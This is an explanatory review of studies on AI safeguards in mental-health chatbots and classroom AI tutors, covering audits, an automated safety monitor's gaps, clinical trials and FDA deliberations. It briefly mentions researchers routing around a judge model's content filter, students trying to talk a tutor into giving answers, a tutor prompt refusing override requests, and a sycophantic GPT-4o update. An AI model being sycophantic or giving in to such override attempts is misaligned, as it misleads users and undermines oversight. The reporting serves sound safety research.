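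A judge model's own safeguards can also interfere with an audit. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a test of Ash in 90 conversations with the simulated users from SIM-VAIL. When the researchers first tried GPT-5.2 as a judge, a content filter cut off its output on these conversations, and they had to access the model another way. An auditor who overlooked this problem could leave the most disturbing conversations out of the results.

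### An automated safety monitor

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested ASTRA, a monitor independent of the chatbot it checks. ASTRA uses a version of GPT-5 to read a complete conversation and look for eight problems, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's.

Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations for the test. They were instructed to make about half of the problems obvious and half subtle, such as a user who describes life as pointless. A clinician and a research assistant then labelled each conversation independently, and a third person settled the 6% of labels on which they disagreed. The table compares ASTRA's labels with theirs.

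| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 100% | 100% |
| User has thoughts of harming others | 94% | 98% |
| User flirts | 100% | 98% |
| User misuses the chatbot | 85% | 98% |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 74% | 100% |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of harming others | 93% | 99% |
| Chatbot flirts | 94% | 100% |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% | 99% |

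ASTRA identified every user who had thoughts of self-harm but missed about a quarter of the chatbot's poor responses to them. In the Ash audit, the LLM judge only had to find users at risk, and psychologists then checked the responses. If ASTRA did both jobs, it might find nearly all the users at risk but undercount the poor responses.

Even the perfect scores are uncertain because the test was small. Only 21 conversations involved a user with thoughts of self-harm, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 84% to 100%. The interval for specificity is 95% to 100%. At the 1% prevalence in the random sample of Ash conversations, a specificity of 95% would produce about five false alarms for every true case.

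The raters also worked from the same instructions as ASTRA, so their agreement with it shows that ASTRA can apply those instructions much as people do, but not that the instructions cover everything that matters. The conversations contained only the kinds of danger that three clinicians thought to write about, which may not include anything like a private code of shapes and colours.

Szoke and colleagues say their results do not show that ASTRA is ready for deployment, and they call for tests on real conversations. They used scripted conversations partly because real cases are rare.

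## Clinical trials of mental health chatbots

A clinical trial follows the same people for weeks, so researchers can measure how their symptoms change, which they cannot do by auditing conversations. Trials are less useful for measuring safety, because the rules that protect participants also limit how much harm researchers can observe.

### How a trial measures safety

Researchers often exclude people at high risk of suicide from trials of mental health chatbots. This protects those people, but it also removes many of the cases in which a chatbot could do serious harm.

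Researchers also have to define an adverse event. In medical trials, it means any harm to a participant during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. A serious adverse event usually involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability, and someone then judges whether the treatment caused it. These definitions fit chatbots imperfectly, since a person who delays seeing a doctor because a chatbot seems good enough may be harmed without ever reporting an event.

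A trial will record more adverse events if researchers ask every participant about them at fixed times than if they wait for complaints. Researchers can also read the conversations, either all of them or only those a classifier flags. They need a threshold for contacting a participant and a rule for stopping the trial. In large trials, an independent board often advises on when to stop.

### Woebot with a language model

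Woebot was a chatbot that used scripted replies to guide people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a version that used a language model. The trial randomly assigned 81 US adults to the new version and 79 to the scripted one for two weeks in late 2023. It excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

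The new version handled each message in several steps:

1. A classifier looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent attempt. If it found any, the language model never received the message, and the user could open a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise.
3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
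4. Microsoft's content filter checked the message and the reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
5. Woebot's software checked the reply's format and looked for banned words.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no violations. Afterwards, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 replies the model generated and found that none broke the four rules in the prompt. The trial plan included guidelines for stopping after a serious event related to the study. There were no serious adverse events, and the researchers didn't attribute any adverse events to the chatbot.

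The perfect score covers only those four rules. When one user mentioned feeling hungover, Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers considered the reply undesirable but passed it because it gave no diagnosis or medical advice and was not offensive or off-topic. The reviewers were also judging their own company's product.

The paper does not report how many draft replies the filters blocked. They may have blocked none, if the model followed the rules unaided. The first classifier triggered for 17 people using the new version and 13 using the scripted one, but the paper does not state how many of them were in danger. Both versions included this classifier, so the trial could not test its effect.

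The comparison was otherwise good. Both groups did the same exercises, and the blinding seems to have worked, since about two-thirds of each group apparently thought they had the generative version. Satisfaction was similar in both groups, but the trial was too small to establish that the two versions were equally good, and it did not report changes in symptoms. The Woebot app closed in 2025, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*.

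### Therabot

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, holds open-ended conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). Within each category, they randomly assigned people to Therabot or a waiting list. In total, 106 people were assigned to Therabot and 104 to the waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The app prompted the Therabot group to use the chatbot every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

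Symptoms improved significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three categories, at both four and eight weeks. Among Therabot users, the average reductions were 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image, according to Gadget Review's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*. These percentages don't subtract any improvement on the waiting list, so they overstate Therabot's effect if people there improved too. Daily prompts, attention and the expectation of help, none of which a waiting list provides, could also have contributed to the difference.

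Therabot's users had much closer supervision than users of an ordinary app. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, described this supervision at a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meeting on mental health chatbots in November 2025 (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). A classifier flagged possible crises, and staff also read every message in near real time and assessed people's risk when necessary.

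Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Therabot's users sent roughly 26,000 messages in the first four weeks, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. They made about one for every eight users. At the same rates per user, staff would need to make about 12,000 corrections and 14,000 safety interventions in the same period for a product with 100,000 users.

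These interventions were necessary even though the trial had screened out many people at risk. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

### Two pilots published in 2026

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype chatbot from their employer, Spring Health, in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*. They paid 125 US adults to use it for about an hour a week over two weeks, with no comparison group. They excluded people who had a serious mental illness, were in therapy, or had thought about suicide or self-harm in the past two weeks. Only 5.4% of the 3,406 people they screened were eligible, though some exclusions were unrelated to risk, such as those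 based on state of residence.

A classifier, set to be highly sensitive, scanned the conversations for harm to the user, harm by the user and harm to others. Ten people (8%) triggered an alert. A clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours to decide whether to phone the person, and none of the ten needed a call. The five self-harm alerts came from remarks such as feeling like a burden or worrying about a loved one's death, and none involved suicidal thoughts.

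The pilot shows that clinicians could meet a two-hour deadline with ten alerts to review. At the pilot's alert rate, a million users would generate 80,000 alerts every two weeks, and a public product would also attract people whom the pilot excluded. The pilot gives little evidence of how the chatbot treats someone in danger, because the clinicians found nobody in immediate danger. The published safety results cover only flagged conversations, so they cannot show whether the classifier missed anyone.

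*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) tested four weekly group counselling sessions combined with a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The participants were students in Romania with mild to moderate symptoms, and the researchers excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts or a current disorder. Nineteen students started and 17 finished. Their anxiety fell, but without a comparison group the researchers could not tell whether the counselling, the chatbot or the passage of time was responsible.

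Therapists could read only the conversations that students chose to share or flagged as inappropriate. No student flagged one, and the researchers report that no inappropriate interactions occurred, but this is weak evidence because a student may not recognise bad advice. The paper's averages imply that the students had about 74 conversations and shared 31, of which 26 came from one student, so the therapists saw only about five of the other 48. Some students valued the chatbot because they could use it at night, when no therapist was available.

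Use was also light. The median student sent 15 messages in about a month, which gave the chatbot few chances to make a mistake.

### What "no serious adverse events" shows

The four studies differ most in how closely staff watched the conversations.

| | Woebot | Therabot | Spring Health | Student pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People given the generative chatbot | 81 | 106 | 125 | 19 |
| Comparison group | Scripted Woebot | Waiting list | None | None |
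| Length | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| What staff read | Every generated reply, after the trial | Every message, in near real time | Flagged conversations, within 2 hours | Conversations that students shared or flagged |
| Interventions over risk | Not reported | 15 | 0 | None reported |

With so few people, a trial without serious events rules out only common harms. Woebot's 81 users had no serious events in two weeks, but by the rule of three, the true rate over that period could still be as high as 1 in 27.

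A larger trial would not solve the problem if it excluded the people most likely to be harmed. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are suicidal, and that it seriously harms 1 in 100 of them but only 1 in 100,000 of the rest. In ordinary use, it would seriously harm about 1 in 2,000 users. Even a very large trial would put the rate at about 1 in 100,000 if it excluded every suicidal user.

Supervision can also hide a chatbot's faults. If staff correct dangerous advice before a participant acts on it, the trial may record no adverse event, even though an unsupervised user might have been hurt. The result then reflects the chatbot and its supervisors together. Researchers could make it more useful by reporting what the chatbot did before staff intervened. The 13 corrections in the Therabot trial are better evidence of how the chatbot might behave without supervision than a count of serious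 adverse events would be.

### Following users without a control group

A cohort study follows a group of users without assigning them to different treatments. It can come closer to ordinary use than a trial, but it has no assigned comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* followed 299 people with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash for up to 12 months.

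By ten weeks, average symptoms had fallen considerably. Cohen's d was 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. But the study's statistical model classed 57.2% of participants as non-responders, so the average improvement is a poor guide to what a typical user could expect.

The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to Ash. People often sign up for help when they feel especially bad and then recover somewhat anyway. The paper points out that the improvement exceeds the 16% average in the control groups of therapy trials, but those trials recruited different people in other ways. The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so anyone who quit before then because Ash made them feel worse would be missing.

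By week six, depression had worsened in 5 of the 217 people with data, and anxiety had worsened in 4. A randomised trial could compare these rates with those among people who did not use Ash. Worsening symptoms would then be a more informative safety measure than a count of rare emergencies.

The cohort provides better evidence on missed crises than the Spring Health pilot. Ash's classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians confirmed that all 76 involved a potential crisis and that Ash had responded appropriately. The researchers also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions and found no missed crises. By the rule of three, the classifiers could still have missed up to about 18 sessions involving a crisis, so their sensitivity could be as low as 80%.

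These results also come from a selected group, because the study excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, another holds shares in the company and the fifth received a research grant from it.

### A trial that would isolate a safeguard

None of these studies can show which safeguard made a difference, because they tested each chatbot and its safeguards together. In the Woebot trial, the generative version differed from the scripted one in both its language model and its guardrails. Campellone and colleagues suggest a "dismantling study" to measure the contribution of each layer.

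In such a trial, everyone would use the same chatbot, but only a randomly chosen group would also get the safeguard. Staff would monitor both groups equally closely, so that nobody depended on the safeguard alone. Reviewers who did not know which group a user was in would score the chatbot's response to each sign of danger before staff stepped in. The researchers would then ask whether users had sought help and how they were doing.

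To test two safeguards, the researchers could form four groups that receive neither safeguard, only the first, only the second, or both. They could then see whether one safeguard makes the other redundant.

The trial would need to be large, but not impossibly large. If a safeguard cut the share of risky conversations that a chatbot mishandles from 20% to 5%, each group would need about 73 risky conversations to detect the difference. If 1% of sessions involve risk, as in the Ash cohort, each group would need about 7,300 sessions, or more if the same users return often. Showing that the safeguard prevents suicides would take far more people.

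A study by the company Limbic comes close to this design. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026) describes how Limbic randomly assigned 227 volunteers to one session with a human therapist, a language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's "cognitive layer". This layer screens messages for risk, writes the model's instructions and checks its replies. Clinicians rated the transcripts for skill in CBT without knowing who or what had led each session. The models averaged 4.5 with the layer and 3.2 without it, and those with the layer also outscored the human therapists.

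Random assignment makes it likely that the layer caused the improvement. But the layer combines safety checks with clinical reasoning, so the study does not show the effect of the safety checks alone. The study also measured therapeutic skill instead of harm, and the volunteers had reported no risk of hurting themselves. In a separate benchmark, Limbic's risk detector had an F1 score of 0.69 out of a possible 1. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true. The detector therefore makes a fair number of mistakes, but only a trial like the one above could show how much the rest of the system compensates for them.

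### Many safeguards, few tests

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health. They describe many safeguards but very little monitoring of harm.

| Safeguard or safety procedure | Studies, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Further training on selected data | 12 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 9 |
| Some human oversight during use | 7 |
| Exclusion of people with suicidal thoughts | 5 |
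| Replies based on a library of checked material | 4 |
| Formal monitoring of adverse events | 2 |
| A definition of an adverse event | 0 |

Only the Woebot and Therabot trials had formal monitoring, but some failures were still found in the other studies. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens people for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

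The review concludes that chatbots with several layers of protection "appeared to consistently outperform" simpler ones. The studies cannot establish this, because they tested different chatbots on different people and looked for harm in different ways. The review also included few commercial products, whose safeguards may be better or worse.

Hua, Siddals and Ma reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. Of the studies of chatbots based on large language models, 16% tested clinical efficacy, which they define as a reduction in symptoms, and 77% were still at an early stage of validation. The 16% figure is widely misquoted as the share of chatbots that have been rigorously tested for whether they work.

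The 16% is therefore a share of studies, not of chatbots, and *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a later review, correctly reports it that way. The share of chatbots with such evidence is probably lower, since the figure leaves out chatbots that nobody has studied. Studies that tested for a reduction in symptoms were also not necessarily rigorous, because they could have lacked a control group. The figure predates the publication of the Woebot and Therabot trials and does not measure how many studies tested safety.

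### What evidence the FDA might require

The FDA's advisers discussed what a convincing trial would look like at the November 2025 meeting. The agency asked them to consider an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the meeting's summary, the committee wanted:

- a stronger comparison than a waiting list
- as few exclusions as possible
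- measures of how well people function in daily life, as well as symptom scores
- the rate at which the chatbot misses safety events
- tests that begin under clinicians' supervision and proceed in steps

The Therabot trial would fall short on the first two. The random check of unflagged Ash sessions is one way to estimate the rate of missed events, but it would need to include people at higher risk.

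The committee was more cautious about a chatbot that people could buy without a prescription. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. Members also suggested that trials might have to show that a chatbot working alone performs as well as one with human involvement. None of the studies above made that comparison. The committee also wanted companies to keep monitoring for harm and changes in performance after approval, since developers update these systems often.

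Such requirements might not apply to products that companies sell for general wellness. At the meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that the FDA should keep treating wellness products like Ash as low risk. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, in effect rejected that distinction, replying that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The Therabot trial partly supports her concern, since staff had to step in over safety 15 times despite its screening.

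The committee only advises the FDA, which has not yet turned that advice into binding rules for these chatbots. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and asked for comments on how to test them before and after release. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list, reports that by late September the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. The FDA has cleared an app that uses a language model to talk to patients with diabetes, but Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin doses.

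One AI therapist has nevertheless reached American patients without authorisation, through an FDA pilot programme called TEMPO. The FDA (2026) announced the first participant in July. Reuter (2026) explains in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* that companies in the programme are exempt from some requirements before release while they collect data on patients through Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

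Limbic joined with Unpacked, which treats depression through 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics reports that licensed clinicians supervise every patient, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over the treatment. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders. Its data could show how often clinicians have to step in during routine care, but not how safe the voice agent would be without their supervision or for the people the service excludes.

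## Classroom trials of AI tutors with and without safeguards

Researchers can leave out a safeguard more easily in a classroom trial than in a mental health trial, because students without it risk lower marks rather than their lives. A tutor that gives students the answers can raise their scores on practice problems while they learn less, so they do worse when they later work alone. This harm is common enough to measure in a trial of ordinary size.

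Learning loss is a safety problem that is easy to overlook. A student who asks for an answer, gets a correct one and is pleased with it may still learn less than they would have without the tutor. Nothing in the conversation would trigger a risk classifier.

### What a benchmark of answer quality leaves out

To measure learning loss, researchers need an exam that students take without AI:

effect on learning = average exam score of students who practised with the tutor − average exam score of students who practised without it

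A benchmark of answer quality provides neither number, because it scores only the tutor's replies. Suppose two tutors run on the same model, but one states the full solution and the other asks what the student has tried so far. The first would get full marks for correctness, while the second might lose marks for not answering. A designer could reward hints instead, but would then be assuming that hints help students learn, which only a test with students can show.

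*StudentBench* (2026) scores AI tutors by how much students learn. It randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Such a trial takes far more effort than running a benchmark, and the researchers invited about 70,000 students to find enough participants. Because the study compares tutors built on different models, it does not show the effect of any single safeguard.

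### The experiment in Turkey

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They assigned about fifty mathematics classes to one of three conditions: no AI, a plain chat with GPT-4 (GPT Base), or the same chat with safeguards in its prompt (GPT Tutor).

Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. A session had three parts:

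1. A teacher reviewed a topic and worked through examples.
2. Students solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. Those in the two AI groups also had a laptop running the chatbot.
3. Students took an exam without notes, laptops or AI. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

Only the second part differed between the groups. Both sets of marks counted towards students' grades, and the researchers hired independent graders so that teachers' expectations would not influence the results. In the table, each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

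| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the main analysis | 320 | 242 | 277 |
| Practice score, out of 100 | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Difference from no AI | | +48% | +127% |
| Exam score without AI, out of 100 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Difference from no AI | | −17% | −1% |

Both chatbots would have looked successful on practice scores alone. On the exam, the safeguards prevented most or all of the loss, but GPT Tutor's students did no better than students who had only a textbook. The 95% confidence interval for GPT Tutor, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 9% below the control group to 7% above it.

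The size of the loss with GPT Base is uncertain. The 17% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and other differences. The simpler, preregistered comparison puts the GPT Base group 3.5 points, or about 11%, below the control group and 2.8 points below the GPT Tutor group. This comparison also seems to treat classmates' results as independent, which would make its confidence intervals too narrow. However, the GPT Base group did worse than the control group in every version of the analysis.

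Students did not notice the loss. The GPT Base group did not rate their learning or exam performance lower than the control group did. The GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Both AI groups were willing to give up more exam time than the control group for a chatbot's help. A school that relied on student approval would have been misled, as OpenAI was by user approval of its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

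Bastani and colleagues argue that losing skills to chatbots matters more than losing arithmetic skills to calculators, which have reduced the need for them. Chatbots affect a much broader range of skills and often make mistakes, which people need those skills to catch. The argument about mistakes becomes weaker as models improve, but a student who cannot do the mathematics still has no way to tell which answers are wrong.

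The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial cannot show how long the loss lasts. It also covered only one school and one subject.

### What the safeguards consisted of

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both prompts. Even GPT Base had instructions to tutor the student through the problem, but its prompt added "Please follow the student's instructions carefully". When a student asked for the solution, GPT Base typically gave one.

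GPT Tutor's prompt was much longer and combined several measures:

- **Withholding the solution.** GPT-4 must never give the full solution, and must ignore requests to role-play or override its instructions.
- **Giving help gradually.** It should ask to see the student's work before helping, then start with as little information as possible.
- **Checking understanding.** It should say whether an answer is correct, and ask a student who gets there without guidance to explain how.
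- **Staying on topic.** It should discuss only the problem.
- **Using teachers' material.** The prompt included the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and instructed GPT-4 to begin by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, GPT-4 was to warn them that the equation had to be rearranged before they could read off the slope.

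### Which part did the work

GPT Tutor had all these measures at once, so the trial shows only their combined effect. The teachers' solutions could have mattered a great deal, since GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, only 51% of its answers were correct.

If GPT Base's wrong answers had caused the exam loss, the students who used it should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it often got wrong. Logical errors, by far the most common kind, sharply lowered the group's practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. There was weak evidence that arithmetic errors affected exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying answers without working through them.

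Their regression also estimates what would have happened on problems that GPT Base always got right. The results, in points out of 100 compared with no AI, help to separate the measures:

| | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, all problems | +14 | +36 |
| Practice, problems GPT Base always got right | +36 | +34 |
| Exam, all questions | −5.4 | −0.4 |
| Exam, questions matching problems GPT Base always got right | −3.5 | +2.9 |

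GPT Tutor's lead in practice disappears on problems where GPT Base makes no mistakes, so the teachers' solutions probably explain that lead. The exam gap between the two tutors' students does not shrink on these problems, which suggests that something other than correct answers protected students' learning. But the two exam estimates for these problems are imprecise, and neither differs significantly from zero.

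Withholding the solution is the most likely explanation. The most common opening message to GPT Base was some version of "What is the answer?", and this barely changed over the four sessions. By the last session, the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was an attempted answer. But asking students to show their work or warning them about common mistakes could also have helped. The measures may also depend on one another, because hints from a tutor that is wrong half the time could do more harm than good.

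Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so giving them a teacher's solutions matters less. Students using a plain chat with a current model might get excellent practice scores and still learn less than they would without it, because the answers they copy would more often be correct.

Researchers could test the teachers' material and the withholding rule separately by using the four-group design suggested for mental health safeguards. The Turkish trial's software used each student's username to choose the prompt, so it could have given classmates different versions, although they might have shared answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of withholding alone on the exam, researchers would need about 480 students with the rule and 480 without it, or more to allow for clustering by class.

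### Experiments on other limits and forms of help

Several 2026 experiments address similar questions but vary something other than the withholding rule. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students that compared AI help with ordinary software help. The trial also varied whether students had to master a topic before moving on. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right.

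Restricting access to an AI tutor can also reduce learning. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises an experiment in which some students had to study alone before they could use an AI tutor, while others could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores are spread). However, students with continuous access outscored those who had to wait by 0.21 SD, so the delay seems to have removed much of the benefit.

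Even an AI system without special tutoring safeguards can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Students with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test they took without it, and the gain was still there a week later.

The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the Turkish result. A student who copies the solution to an equation can skip the reasoning that the exam will test, while one who asks about an unfamiliar topic probably has to read the reply to write an essay, and may learn the facts along the way. Whether a tutor should withhold answers may therefore depend on whether students are meant to learn the answer itself or how to work it out.

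Teachers could also try to change how students use a chatbot. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested this with an AI assistant for a university econometrics course. Encouraging students to use the assistant did not improve their midterm scores, but guidance on using it to learn improved their final exam results.

### Three larger trials

Three trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary teaching. None of them compared a tutor with and without its safeguards.

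| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 12 secondary schools | Remedial mathematics students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors |
| Tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khanmigo, within Khan Academy | GPT-4o assistant with course materials |
| Did it withhold answers? | Usually | Yes, by design | Only in a mode that few instructors chose |
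| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Courses without the assistant |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Median student wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Main result | Mathematics scores up 0.258 SD | Mathematics scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Final grades down 0.37 SD |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), from Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that tends to ask questions rather than give answers, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Teachers planned these lessons and wrote the opening prompts. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, then discussed the material as a class.

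The gain of 0.258 SD would move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Stronger students gained most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average, compared with 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below.

The safeguard appears to have worked as intended, since an automated analysis by another Gemini model classed only 2.1% of Gemini's messages as giving direct solutions. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, also reports that the share of questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, which he takes as proof that students wanted to understand the material. The students may also have learned that asking for the answer did not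 work.

The comparison classes had no chatbot, so the trial measures the combined effect of Gemini, its safeguard, the devices, the paired work and the teachers' planning. *Teaching with Gemini* describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied students in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers.

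Scores rose slightly, by about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. While 96% of students wrote to the tutor at least once, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Khan Academy's founder emphasises a higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, an estimated effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation in the programme. The figure is reasonable for a school that can keep students in the sessions, but it does not isolate Khanmigo's effect any better than the main result does.

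In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which instructors at a large public university in Maryland would give their students an AI assistant. The assistant answered questions directly by default. Instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had this mode on at the end of term.

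In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Across all courses they were 0.29 SD lower, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access also took part less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 SD. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

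So few students used the assistant that it is hard to see how it could have caused the fall, as Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If 15% of students in the same-course sections used it and nobody else was affected, users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take an average student below the 1st percentile. It is therefore doubtful that this is the Turkish result for GPT Base on a larger scale, though it could look like it.

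Something else must explain most of the difference. Instructors may have changed their teaching when they received the assistant. With only 30 instructors in the trial, those given the assistant may also, by chance, have graded more strictly or used online activities less. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors reduce learning, and it provides almost no evidence about tutors that withhold answers.

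### Why the results differ

Chance may explain some of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee, because the confidence interval for Sierra Leone includes the smaller Tennessee effect. The amount of use probably matters too. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around the chatbot, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues found that nearly half of the elementary students assigned to use an AI reading tutor on their own never used it, despite having time set aside.

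A safeguard might reduce use. Some Tennessee students tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the answers, according to Chalkbeat, and others may have given up on it because it refused. In Turkey, students sent more messages to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base, but their practice counted towards their grades and they could not open other websites. A student at home can switch to a chatbot that gives answers. The Tennessee trial did not include a version of Khanmigo without the rule against giving answers, so it could not test whether withholding them drives students away.

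The effect also depends on what the tutor replaces. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so a chatbot may help students more there than in Tennessee, where many students in the comparison group already had practice software.

The trials also measured learning differently. Those in Sierra Leone and Tennessee used standardised tests, but the Maryland trial used course grades, which can reflect participation and an instructor's standards. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used mainly supervised pen-and-paper exams and found a gain of 0.32 SD. Its instructors designed their own AI tools, so they were probably more committed to using them than the Maryland instructors were.

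*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations from an AI science tutor for British students preparing for GCSE exams. But 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the last one, and dropout was higher in the comparison group. If weaker students were more likely to leave the AI group than the comparison group, the tutor's effect would look larger than it was.

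### Content safety for children

A school chatbot can also harm children in ways that a mathematics test would not detect, for example by producing sexual content or mishandling a message about abuse. These trials were designed to measure learning, so they provide little evidence about such failures.

The Sierra Leone report describes what the messages were about. Of 113,344 messages, 97.4% were in conversations on the curriculum, which leaves about 2,900 that were not. The off-topic share is not a failure rate, because a joke, a question about football and a plea for help would all count as off-topic, and an on-topic reply could still be insulting. Reviewers looking for harmful exchanges could sensibly start with those 2,900 messages, then check a random sample of the rest. Even if they read all 7,421 conversations and found no harmful replies, the true rate of harmful replies could be as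 high as about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

The classroom conditions also made some dangers unlikely to arise. The trial restricted Gemini to students aged 13 or over and limited their accounts to Guided Learning. Each student shared a screen with a classmate while a teacher walked around the room. A child who wanted to talk about self-harm would be unlikely to raise it there, so the results may not apply to a child using the same chatbot alone at home.

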